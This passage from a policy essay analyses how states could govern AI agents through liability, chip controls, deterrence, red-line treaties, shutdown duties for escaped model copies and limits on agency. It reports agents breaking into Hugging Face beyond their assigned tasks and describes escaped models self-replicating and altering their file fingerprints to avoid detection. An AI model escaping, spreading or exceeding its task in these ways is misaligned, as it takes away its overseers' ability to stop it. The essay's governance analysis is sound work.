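The main weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth €50 billion has an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of escaping and doing €500 billion of damage. The expected damage is €500 million a year, but the developer can lose only €50 billion, so its own expected loss is €50 million a year. It would refuse to spend €100 million a year on a safeguard that removes the risk, although everyone else would gain. Compulsory insurance, which many countries require of nuclear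 plant operators, would reduce the gap between the expected damage and the developer's expected loss, and a regulator can withdraw a licence before any damage occurs.

Chips offer another point of control, since only a few countries can make the most advanced ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes combining export controls with chips that can report their location, so that smuggling is easier to spot. Governments could use the same controls to withhold chips from countries that ignore the red lines.

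China would probably see controls on new chips as an attempt to hold it back and try harder to make its own. The controls also wouldn't cover chips already sold, including those in household devices that may soon be able to run self-replicating models. They are more useful against self-improvement, because developing the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips.

### The threat of sabotage

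*Superintelligence Strategy* is better known for a proposal that needs no agreement. It assumes that every major power would try to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence. Each would threaten to sabotage its rivals' projects, so none would dare to finish one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically only as a last resort.

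The research that would trigger sabotage is close to what the red line on self-improvement forbids. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes deterring "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. METR took eleven weeks to judge how much of the work people still did at a company that cooperated. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge this from outside, and a wrong guess could start a conflict.

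Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They also think the line can be somewhat vague, since the United States has deterred cyberattacks on its power grid without specifying what would provoke retaliation. Some critics think AI could improve itself within days, before anyone could respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months or years. They expect the threats to push rivals towards inspections and enforceable agreements. Hendrycks has also signed the Global Call, so he evidently doesn't see deterrence and red lines as alternatives.

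More seriously, deterrence could become more dangerous as security improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI projects may become so resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage that a rival could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This advice is hard to reconcile with a red line on self-replication, because a developer that leaves its systems open to foreign saboteurs may also make it easier for its own agents to take their model files and escape. A missile strike on the developer's data centre also wouldn't stop a copy in another country.

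### Three older agreements

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite older agreements as precedents, and three of these show how much enforcement can vary.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no body to verify compliance. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which other members had no right to inspect. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

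The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, who visit declared sites. Any member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, though none ever has. Of the three, it comes closest to what the Global Call's organisers want, which is a treaty overseen by an independent body.

The 2005 UN declaration on human cloning is not legally binding. States had first tried to negotiate a treaty. Nearly all wanted to ban cloning to produce a baby, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The General Assembly instead adopted a vague declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against it. Talks on AI could fail in the same way if states agree that no AI should escape human control but disagree about whether AI may help design its successors.

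The AI red lines most resemble the cloning declaration but have not got as far. The declaration names a practice that states should prohibit, and it won 84 votes. But the leaders' call of September 2026 prohibits no AI behaviour and had the support of about 20 countries.

Pledges about military AI have also had limited support. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding text, and the United States and China did not, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. The Dutch defence minister described the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones that have them.

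### Copies that nobody can fine

A fine may make the drug agent's developer more careful next time, but it does not stop a copy already running on a stranger's server. Somebody has to find and stop that copy, and they may have had no part in making it.

A reporting duty for self-replication would need a deadline of hours, because the copies can multiply. Suppose three copies escape and their number doubles every day, a rate made up for illustration. There are 24 copies after three days, when New York's law would require a report, and about 98,000 after 15 days, the normal deadline in California.

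A shutdown duty would have to cover the companies that rent out servers as well as the developers. The developer would send them a description of the escaped model, and they would search their machines, stop any match and keep the evidence. Because an agent could change the digital fingerprint of its model file by altering a single number, the server companies would also have to look for other signs of the model, such as a very large data transfer followed by days of heavy computing. They would need legal permission to inspect their customers' machines, and protection from lawsuits if they shut down the wrong customer's machines.

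Police have a partial precedent for removing AI copies from private computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, malicious software on a huge number of computers, and used them to send an update that later removed it. This worked because the infected machines took instructions from central servers. Police could not use this method on an AI model that runs independently on each machine.

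At Venice, IDAIS called on every state to set up an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents, and on these authorities to write a global contingency plan together. The response to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 offers a model for such cooperation. Within five months, states adopted two conventions. One requires governments to notify other countries of a nuclear accident whose fallout could reach them, and the other sets out how countries ask for and give help. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both, which shows that rivals can accept emergency duties quickly, at least after a disaster.

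No state has accepted comparable duties for AI. The signatories of the Paris Call support better early warning of serious incidents, including loss of control, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The shutdown commitment in the same declaration comes from the developers, not the governments.

The US–China incident channel is also limited. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise a channel for "incidents" without defining the word. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wondered whether it covers a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Treasury Secretary Bessent said each country would be able to notify the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, according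 to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). On that description, the channel would not cover a model copy of unknown origin.

### One escape, three countries

Suppose an AI laboratory in a state outside the red-lines treaty reports that one of its models has copied itself to computers in three countries. The first copy runs on a cloud server in the Netherlands that the model rented through the laboratory's account. The second is on a university computer in Kenya that the model broke into. The third is on a rented server in another country outside the treaty.

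The table compares today's rules with a treaty that combines the IDAIS and Global Call proposals with the emergency duties described above. Nobody has drafted such a treaty, so the last column assumes that the Netherlands and Kenya have joined one.

| Where | Who can act today | Who could act under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Home state of the laboratory | The government, under its own law | The same government, because the technical body has no right to inspect a non-member |
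| Netherlands | The laboratory and the cloud company; the EU's AI Office too, if the laboratory sells the model in the EU | The Dutch regulator, which must have the copy stopped within hours and search for others |
| Kenya | The university and the police, because breaking into a computer is a crime | The Kenyan regulator, with technical help from the body and other members |
| Third country | The server company, and the authorities if local law allows | The same people, because a treaty does not bind a state that hasn't joined |

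Today, the result depends largely on the laboratory's goodwill. It can close the Dutch account within minutes and warn the Kenyan university, but it can't make the university respond. Police forces can help one another through the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members keep a 24-hour contact point and can ask each other to preserve computer data. That convention is for criminal investigations, and a copy on a properly rented server may not involve any crime. No one can declare that the model crossed a red line, and the university pays for its own repairs unless it wins a lawsuit abroad.

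Under the treaty, the technical body can't enter the laboratory, but it can examine the Dutch and Kenyan copies and confirm that the model replicated. It sends a description to all members the same day. The two regulators stop the copies they know about and search for more, and a members' fund could cover the university's costs. The members can fine the laboratory only if it does business in their countries, but they can close their markets to AI from its home state.

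The laboratory reported the escape itself, though. If a whole national industry loses its foreign customers as a result, the next laboratory will be tempted to hide an escape. American aviation regulators face a similar problem and generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The treaty could likewise keep markets open when a laboratory reports an escape within hours and hands over its records, and close them only when a laboratory hides one.

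To deal with the remaining copy, the members can offer help to the third country's government and block network traffic from the server. They could also sabotage the server, but that would mean attacking a country that had done nothing except stay out of a treaty. If the government refuses to act, the copy keeps running and could be back on another Dutch server within days.

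## What a services-only world requires states to agree

A copy of an AI model that keeps running in a country outside a treaty is a disaster only if other countries can't protect themselves from it. If they can, states may not have to agree on much. Two arguments in Drexler's report on AI services suggest this, though he never writes that coordination is unnecessary. He thinks people would have little reason to build general agents, and that a world with very capable services could withstand any that somebody built anyway.

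### The case for needing little agreement

Drexler argues in section 12 of his report that general agents offer "no compelling value". He lists things people might want from AI, such as driving a car, caring for a patient, disarming an opponent or writing a symphony, and each is a service that doesn't need every ability at once. Military rivalry, economic competition and the wish to improve people's lives therefore create demand for services. Curiosity and the old dream of building a human-like mind create demand for general agents, but he considers these drives weaker. On this view the drug company would lose little under a ban, since it can already get its trial plan, hospital contracts and regulatory dossier from services.

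In section 12.10, Drexler nonetheless expects people to build general agents unless somebody prevents them, so he also needs an argument about defence. He begins it in section 31 with Bostrom's definition of a "superpower". An AI has a superpower in an area such as hacking or strategic planning if its ability there substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI could be far better than any human hacker and still have no superpower, because defenders might have equally good systems.

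Section 32 describes how governments could prepare their defences. AI systems would first play attackers and defenders in simulations that favour the attackers, until the defenders found measures that held with a wide margin. Governments would deploy these measures before any dangerous agent existed. They would then monitor what untrustworthy actors were physically able to do, and step in early when something looked threatening. Section 29.5 adds that the defenders could give their systems far more resources than any attacker had, so a rogue agent would face opponents with better tools and much more time to prepare.

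Drexler is also optimistic about software, and points out that engineers can already prove mathematically that some operating systems are secure. Such proofs are valuable, but they would not have protected Hugging Face, where the agents used credentials that users had accidentally made public.

Drexler's defence also requires more agreement between states than it first appears to. The monitoring has to cover any actor that might be untrustworthy, which would include laboratories and data centres in rival states. A government can watch those only with the rival's consent or by spying. Many defensive tools can also be used to attack, as Drexler acknowledges in section 32.3. An AI service that finds software faults for engineers to repair is also useful to somebody planning a break-in, so one state's preparations may alarm another. In section 32.6, Drexler acknowledges that he leaves open how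 the interests of powerful actors could align well enough for any of this to happen.

### The missing head start

Drexler's defence depends on a period of "unopposed preparation" (section 32.4), in which people have very capable services and nobody yet has a dangerous agent. Critics of his report have asked how this period would arise, since services good enough to design the world's defences should also be good enough to design an agent. Somebody might not even need a new design, because they could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans and give both access to the internet.

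Drexler answers in section 12.9 that general agents require conceptual breakthroughs and services do not. This is the weakest step in his argument. In section 13 he argues that an agent is no simpler than a set of services with the same abilities, because it has to contain all the same functions. That is a good reason to expect services first, but it doesn't show that agents would come much later.

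A supporter of Drexler could reply that the assembled pair is safer than the agents he had in mind. The planner works for an hour and stops, the executor takes one step and stops, and people can read the plan in between. This is an advantage as long as they read it. The drug company's staff gave up this advantage when they wrote a script to pass each output straight from one to the other.

The critics also think Drexler overlooks a strong motive for building general agents. Even if services could do the same useful work, a government or company might want the first general agent because it could give them a decisive lead while everyone else is still unprepared. On a smaller scale, an agent told to make money by any legal means could be worth a great deal to its owner even if it added nothing to the economy that services couldn't. Drexler himself writes in section 14.8 that such agents, which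 he calls "money-maximizers", present particularly difficult problems.

Good defences make an early lead less valuable, but the more people chase a lead, the less time anyone has to build those defences. A government that expects its rivals to prepare calmly can do the same, while one that expects a race has reason to race. Governments could settle what to expect of each other by agreeing to prepare together, so even the optimistic version of Drexler's argument works better with some coordination.

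### The pull towards agents

Some critics, such as the essayist Gwern Branwen, doubt that a services-only world would last even if nobody wanted to seize power. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* discusses tool AIs, which only provide information and leave every action to people. This is a narrower category than AI services, which may act within their jobs. The essay calls a world that relies on tools a "highly unstable equilibrium", because anyone who switches to agents will outcompete those who don't.

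One of his reasons is speed. Suppose a trial plan takes ten hours, nine for the AI system and one for the person who checks it. Skipping the check would save a tenth of the time. If the system becomes a hundred times faster, the plan takes about 1.1 hours, nearly all of it checking, and skipping the check would make the work about twelve times faster. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves, even if the person is as careful as before.

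The person may also stop adding anything. Branwen's example is a form of chess in which each human player works with a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

This pressure differs greatly between fields. A clinical trial lasts for years because patients take time to recover or fall ill, so an hour's checking barely delays it. In high-speed trading, or in defending a network against other AI systems, an hour is far too long. Drexler draws a similar distinction in section 27. This distinction suggests that states would find a services-only rule easy to keep in medicine and hardest to keep in armed forces, where they also trust one another least.

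Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An AI system learns more from less data if it can choose what to look at next, how long to think and which outside sources to consult. Similarly, a medical trial that can stop once the evidence is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients required by a fixed design. He also offers a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can choose only to answer, so it can do whatever a tool does, and sometimes more.

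Much of this evidence concerns choices within a single job, such as which part of an image to examine. A services-only world would allow those choices. The proof also assumes that the agent has learned when to stop acting, which OpenAI's agents evidently had not when they broke into Hugging Face. Branwen shows convincingly that a system with some freedom performs better than one without any, but this doesn't imply that a system with an open-ended goal performs better than one with a bounded job, which is the relevant comparison.

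Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler, comes closer to that comparison in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), short for comprehensive AI services. He argues that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that competes with a single agent. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind almost all the time, and he doesn't see how several services could share that impression. The boundaries between services also have to make sense to people, and he expects systems without such boundaries to perform better.

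Ngo also describes how a company could move from using AI services to using an AI agent. When its chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, the owners no longer need a chief executive. They connect the advising system to the systems that carry out its advice and tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

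Drexler and Ngo disagree less about what would help states coordinate than about whether they will. In Ngo's summary, Drexler thinks that services will make it much easier to prevent dangerous agents, by helping people to coordinate and monitor one another, "if the political will can be mustered". This is plausible, since investigators of the Hugging Face break-in already relied on AI to review the evidence, and treaty inspectors would need it even more. But Ngo would not rely on global coordination, because it is hard and people are generally bad at it. He also expects agents to overtake services eventually, so he would rather have technical researchers work on making those agents safe.

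### What happened to the premise

Drexler wrote before foundation models, which are large general models that a developer trains once and then adapts to many tasks with little extra work. His readers could easily picture a separate system for each job, such as translation or chemistry. Anyone building an agent would have had to combine these systems. Today the same model can translate, write software and answer medical questions. Turning it into an agent takes instructions, tools and a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step.

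Drexler now accepts that large language models have made general agents easier to develop than he thought, and that they weaken his argument about complexity significantly, though not decisively. He thinks people will probably develop such agents. He still knows of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent is more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of systems with separate tasks. He expects the main danger to come from people who use AI carelessly or maliciously.

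AI companies spent 2025 and 2026 building and selling agents because it makes business sense and their users want them, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*. Anthropic's engineers produced more code as Claude gained more freedom to act, which fits Branwen's argument. The premise that agents would be unwanted is therefore wrong for agents in general.

A narrower version of the services-only rule, which bars only agents with open-ended goals, may survive. Most agents on sale do a job that ends, such as repairing a fault in a program, and Drexler always counted stable agents with a task among the things services could provide. Nobody has yet shown that customers need an agent with an open-ended goal. But a company can sell the same model to repair a fault or to run a shop, and the only difference may be what the customer types.

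Giving an agent a bounded task also does not reliably bound its behaviour. Each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had only one exercise to solve. Drexler expected the drive for efficiency to discourage anything beyond the task, but OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. His expectation might hold if developers penalised it in training, which they can choose to do and a government could require.

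The events of 2026 also contradict half of the claim about defence. Preparation can no longer be unopposed, because agents able to break into companies already exist and run on the same models as the services that would protect those companies. The other half has held up so far. The agents at Hugging Face had far fewer resources than everyone else combined, and the company cut them off within days. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents got in where defences were careless or nobody expected an attack, so preparing in advance would probably have helped.

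### Three levels of agreement

How much states must agree on depends on which parts of Drexler's case one accepts. If defence against agents works, states could leave agents unrestricted and cooperate to protect themselves. If it works only against occasional accidents, they would also have to forbid dangerous conduct by agents. If agents would eventually overwhelm any defence, states would have to stop people from building general agents, and only that agreement would create a services-only world.

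| Agreement | What states must observe | How many must join | What one defector costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defence | Attacks, escaped copies and weak points, mostly in their own networks | Any number, and each new member helps | A hiding place for copies and a source of attacks |
| Ban on dangerous conduct | What agents do, compared with what their operators and the owners of other systems allow | The states where most agents run and where most developers sit | More incidents, and cheaper agents for the defector's companies |
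| Ban on building general agents | What developers build, including in secret and for their own use | Every state with an actor able to build one | Possibly the whole benefit of the ban |

**Shared defence** is the easiest to start. Two countries can warn each other about new kinds of attack, fix the same software flaws and have their cloud companies search for the same escaped model, and both are safer even if nobody else joins. Most of the information they need is in their own networks. Only Drexler's fuller version, which includes monitoring untrusted actors, requires inspections abroad. Under shared defence, the drug company may still build any agent it likes, but it takes more care with password security.

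A country that stays out of the agreement does limited damage. It may harbour copies of an escaped model, and its agents may attack others, but the members have planned for attacks. If their defences prove too weak, the agreement provides no other protection.

**A ban on dangerous conduct** would let the drug company run its agent but forbid the agent to enter a hospital's computers without permission or copy itself beyond the company's control. Inspectors would depend mainly on the operator's records. Because an agent acts repeatedly, they would have many chances to notice a violation, though usually only after it had happened.

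The ban would need to include the main AI-developing countries and the countries that host most of the world's servers. A state that stayed out could let its companies save money on monitoring. If monitoring made up a fifth of the cost of running an agent, for instance, those companies could undercut everyone else by up to a fifth. That would hurt companies in member states, but it would give the outside state only a price advantage and no new ability, since members would have agents too. Members could offset this advantage with a tariff.

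**A ban on building general agents** removes that reassurance. Members have given up general agents, so a defector that builds one may be the only state to have one. The better everyone else keeps the ban, the more that agent might be worth. Drexler's claim that general agents add little to services matters most here. If he is right, a defector gains little and the ban is easy to keep. If Ngo is right that general agents would eventually overtake services, the temptation to defect is greatest where one breach does the most harm.

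Inspectors would also have to recognise a forbidden agent. Drexler sees no sharp line between services and agents, and the last step from one to the other may be a short program that leaves no trace outside the company. Inspectors could look for systems that run for months without human review, keep their own memory from job to job, or control their own budget. Some harmless software would also do each of these things. Drafters would have to accept some false alarms, or set the limit far enough below a general agent that crossing it slightly does no harm.

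The number of states that must join depends on who can obtain a capable model. Only a few actors can train one from scratch, but many more could build an agent around a model with published weights. A ban on general agents would therefore also need a rule against publishing the weights of the most capable models, or it would have to bind almost everybody.

Drexler expects in section 33 that many groups will have advanced AI. This would help defence, because no single system could outweigh the rest, but it would also mean more groups could break the ban. In section 34 he allows that fast progress could concentrate ability in one leading developer, and the high cost of foundation models has pushed in that direction. A few companies are easier to inspect, but if one of them breaks the ban, the others may be too far behind to contain what it builds.

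*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection to restricting agents while promoting tools. The overhang is the planning ability that large language models (LLMs) accumulate before anyone builds a dangerous agent to use it. The post suggests that researchers will build agents anyway because they love making things, and that it might be better to build them soon, before the tools get much stronger. By this reasoning, breaking the ban in its tenth year could be worse than breaking it in its first, because the defector would start with far better services. But the defenders would have those services too, and ten years to use them. Building agents sooner would also give up the chance that the ban holds.

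### How long would a ban last?

A simple calculation shows how reliable the parties to a ban on general agents would have to be. Suppose n actors could each build a general agent, and each has a chance p of doing so in any given year. The chance that none of them does so over T years is:

(1 − p)ⁿᵀ

If ten actors each have an independent 2% chance of defecting in any year, the ban has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of surviving one year, 36% of surviving five and 13% of surviving ten. The first defection would come after five and a half years on average, even though each actor looks very reliable on its own. For the ban to have a 90% chance of lasting five years, each actor's yearly chance of defecting would have to be about 0.2%.

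The 2% figure is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real one. The number of actors matters as much. At 2%, the ban would have a 74% chance of lasting five years with three actors, and would almost certainly fail with a hundred. If chips become cheaper or more companies learn to train strong models, the number of actors will grow while the treaty is in force.

The formula also assumes that the actors decide independently, which rivals rarely do. If all ten always defected together or not at all, the chance that nobody defects would be 98% over one year and 90% over five, but a failure would mean ten general agents instead of one. Real states would fall between these two extremes. A rumour that one laboratory is cheating might tempt several others to follow, and an inspection that disproved the rumour would keep them all in the agreement.

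Finally, the calculation counts every defection as a disaster, and defence can change that. Let d be the chance that the others contain a defector's agent before it does serious harm. The chance of getting through T years without an uncontained agent becomes:

(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿᵀ

The table keeps ten actors and a yearly chance of 2%.

| Chance that defence contains an agent | One year | Five years | Ten years |
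|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

A defence that works nine times out of ten reduces risk as much as making every actor ten times less likely to defect. Both cut p(1 − d), the chance that an actor defects and the defence fails, from 2% to 0.2%. States that find it hard to trust one another could therefore get much of the same protection by preparing defences together. Good defences may also lower p, because a general agent is less tempting if it probably won't give its owner a lead.

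The 90% figure is generous, though, because it treats each defection as a single contest. If a state protects its agent and keeps running it, the defence has to hold every year, and a defence with a 90% chance of holding each year has only a 59% chance of holding for five years (0.9⁵). The members would need a way to find the agent and get it switched off, by agreement or by force, while their defences still held.

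## How far the red lines meet those requirements

A services-only world requires states to stop everyone from building general agents. The red lines on self-replication and power-seeking do not ban such agents, and they forbid some programs that a services-only world would allow.

### Four systems under two rules

Four invented systems show the difference.

- The drug company's agent has worked for eighteen months to bring the drug to market. It has kept within a budget that the board approved, and it has never copied itself.
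- A service that reads patient records splits each large job by starting copies of itself, up to a limit of 50 that an engineer set. It deletes them when the job ends.
- A student's program uses a small AI model to guess the passwords of internet-connected cameras, and installs itself, model included, on each camera it gets into. The student meant to test it at home, but it got out.
- A research system at an AI company designs its own successor and runs the experiments, while a director signs off every stage.

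| System | Under the Beijing red lines | In a services-only world |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company's agent | Lawful, if it cannot reach its own model files | Excluded as a general agent, or something close to one |
| Record-reading service | Lawful, if a standing permission counts as explicit approval | Allowed |
| Camera program | Breaches the line on replication, and probably the one on power-seeking | Not excluded, because it is far from general |
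| Research system | Lawful, because a person approves and helps | Depends on what it builds |

The agent's influence over hospitals and regulators grows every month, but only in ways the company has allowed, so it is hard to call the growth undue. The Beijing wording could still cover the agent because it forbids the ability to self-copy as well as the act. The developer can comply by keeping the model's files out of the agent's reach. In a services-only world, the agent would be ruled out even if it behaved well, because it pursues an open-ended goal across medicine, law and finance.

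The record-reading service copies itself constantly, yet both rules allow it. For a 40,000-page job, 50 copies read 800 pages each and then disappear. The copying speeds up the work but doesn't broaden the service's goal or keep it running longer. Drafters could remove any doubt about the engineer's blanket approval by accepting a standing permission that states a maximum number of copies.

The camera program breaches the replication line because nobody approved its spread. It can't write a contract or plan a trial, so a ban on general agents doesn't cover it, and a services-only world would have to rely on hacking laws and better passwords to stop it. The replication line wouldn't cover it either if the model stayed on a rented server and only a short script moved from camera to camera, because no AI system would have copied itself.

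The red lines allow the research system to build any successor, as long as the director signs off on it. In a services-only world, whether a successor is acceptable would depend on what it can do, regardless of whether the director signed off. A successor that predicts the shapes of proteins would be acceptable, but one that can run a company would not. The research system itself might also be unacceptable in that world if the company told it to keep improving AI indefinitely and let it direct a growing share of the company's chips.

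### What full compliance would secure

The red lines ban dangerous conduct, which is stricter than shared defence but less strict than a ban on building general agents. They go a little further where they forbid an ability, because that limits what developers may build.

If every developer and government had kept to all five red lines that IDAIS published in Beijing, OpenAI's agents would have stayed out of Hugging Face. Testers could trust their results more, because no system could consistently deceive them. No AI system would escape to someone else's server by its own choice, so operators could still switch off their agents when something went wrong. That would be a large gain, because people can recover from many of a system's mistakes if they can still stop it.

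They might not want to stop it, though. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues against building smarter-than-human general agents, describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it, because the systems might be so useful that people let them make most of the important decisions. If ten thousand companies each ran an agent like the drug company's, the agents could together manage much of the economy without doing anything a red line forbids. A company that switched its agent off would then lose business to the others.

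Humans can also approve harmful actions. A general who orders an agent to copy itself into another country's power stations has given explicit human approval. The cyberattack line applies to attacks that AI can carry out "autonomously", and the general's lawyers would argue that an attack under orders is not autonomous. The red lines also don't stop one state or company from gaining a decisive lead, as long as people approve each new system.

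### The case for starting there

People who want a services-only world still have to decide whether to support the red lines in the meantime. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* consider the red lines the most practical step available now, since even rivals could agree on a minimum. As evidence that limits can hold, they cite a dispute in early 2026 over a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic refused to give up two limits in the contract, on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to uphold the same limits.

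That episode shows that a company can refuse a powerful customer, but both limits concern how people use AI rather than how AI agents behave. The organisers also count the US vice-president, JD Vance, among leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with Washington's rejection of international rules. Rivals may share an interest in minimum rules, but they have not yet agreed on any for the behaviour of AI agents.

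The organisers also argue that red lines deal first with the most severe and potentially irreversible harms. An escaped copy fits that description well, since nobody may be able to recall it. The gradual surrender that Aguirre describes could be just as hard to reverse, but it would probably take longer and happen in plain view, giving people more chances to object. So it makes sense to deal with escapes first, provided governments then deal with gradual surrender too.

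Another argument, which can be inferred from the campaigners' plans though they don't spell it out, is that institutions states build for a modest rule could later enforce a stricter one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required states only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 its members agreed to phase them out completely, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. The International Atomic Energy Agency got a model agreement with stronger inspection rights in 1997, after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

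AI inspectors could build on their early work in the same way. The records they need to enforce a ban on unauthorised access would also help them recognise general agents, for example by showing which agents run for months without human review. These records would not reveal an agent that a company had built in secret, so inspectors would still need new powers to enforce a stricter rule.

### The case against

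The opposite worry, also an inference, is that a red line makes everything short of it seem acceptable, and another precedent supports it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both superpowers then carried out more tests underground than they had carried out in total before the treaty. Much of the public protest had been about radioactive fallout, and pressure for a complete ban weakened once people had less fallout to fear. States adopted a treaty against all tests only in 1996, and it is still not in force.

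The drug company could likewise advertise its agent as compliant with the red lines, even though nobody had judged whether such agents are a good idea. The campaigners can reply that general agents are already legal almost everywhere, so a red line can't make them more legal. IDAIS also called its list "non-exhaustive" and planned to extend it. To reduce the risk that compliance is mistaken for approval, a treaty could set a date for reviewing its limits and state that it doesn't approve a practice merely by leaving it out.

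Human approval could also become a formality. Aguirre's essay illustrates this with a large company whose employees all work a hundred times faster than its chief executive. If the chief executive went home for sixteen hours, each employee would do 1,600 hours of work, or about forty normal working weeks. The next morning, the chief executive could sign whatever was on the desk but could hardly understand it.

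A human check can help when the people doing it have a source of information that doesn't depend on the system they are checking. In 1980, US computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). A red line could similarly require anyone who approves a new AI system to use some evidence that the old system didn't prepare.

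Finally, AI systems may cross the line before anyone enforces it. By Aguirre's count, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. If negotiators began a red-lines treaty in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would take effect in mid-2030. Aguirre also warns that an ability is exceedingly difficult to reverse once it has spread widely. The Fudan researchers think eleven systems have already crossed the line on replication.

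This is a good argument against relying on the red lines alone, and for measures that one country can take at once, such as liability or licences. It isn't an argument for a stricter treaty, which would probably take longer to negotiate. Even a late treaty would apply to the next generation of models, which may be much better at keeping themselves running outside a laboratory.

### Is agreement really so hard?

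Most of this dispute assumes that states and companies can agree on very little. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questions that assumption in *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026). She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are racing to build powerful AI but also say that it poses a huge risk. She asks whether they could really fail to arrange a pause if they talked and decided that they wanted one.

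The leader of China would also have to agree, and she asks what exactly makes that impossible. Perhaps nobody has his phone number, or he won't talk to the executives, or he would build AI no matter how dangerous it was to his own country. She lists these possibilities to show how weak they sound when stated. The executives are rich, powerful and in some cases unusually good at negotiation, and she doesn't think they are trying their hardest.

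Later events partly support Grace. Altman quickly matched Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators, and the White House accord that six firms signed in September covered all four men's companies. But neither agreement stops anyone from building anything. Grace also assumes that the executives could work out verification, whereas employees of leading AI companies wrote in July that the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't yet exist. And an agreement among competitors to stop developing a product could break competition law unless governments permitted it.

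The answer to her question affects what campaigners should ask for. If agreement is easier than people assume, those who ask only for red lines are asking for too little, but if it is as hard as it looks, red lines may be the most they can get. Her post doesn't settle how hard agreement would be, but it shows that people often call it hard without saying who would refuse or why.

### Proposals that limit agency itself

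Some researchers would restrict the kinds of AI people build instead of forbidding particular acts. Aguirre would cap computing power and require licenses for AI with the riskiest combinations of abilities. Mitchell and colleagues would rule out the highest level of autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes developing a powerful AI with no goals of its own.

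| Proposal | What it would forbid that the red lines allow | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Models above a computing cap, and unlicensed general agents at expert level | A halt at the cap, and much more state control of computing | One author's plan, with a public campaign |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run their own code beyond set limits | Possibly many programming agents | Four researchers and a second paper with a similar title |
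| Bengio and colleagues | Nothing by itself, because it is a research plan | Years of research, and fewer tasks that run without people | A non-profit with more than $35 million |

None of the laws and declarations that governments have adopted restricts agency itself in any of these ways.

### A cap on computing power

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and the intelligence of a human expert. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow. He would regulate AI systems according to how many of these properties they have. The developer of a system with two of them would have to register it before training and pass independent audits before release. The developer of a system with all three would need permission before training, then a safety case that covers, among other things,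 a kill switch that nobody can remove.

The drug company's agent would probably have all three properties, so this plan would license it rather than ban it. In the meantime, Aguirre expects liability law to discourage companies from building such agents. Developers would be strictly liable for any harm, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. He hopes companies would then choose not to build full general agents until they could control them. He would also forbid self-replicating systems, so his plan includes part of the red lines.

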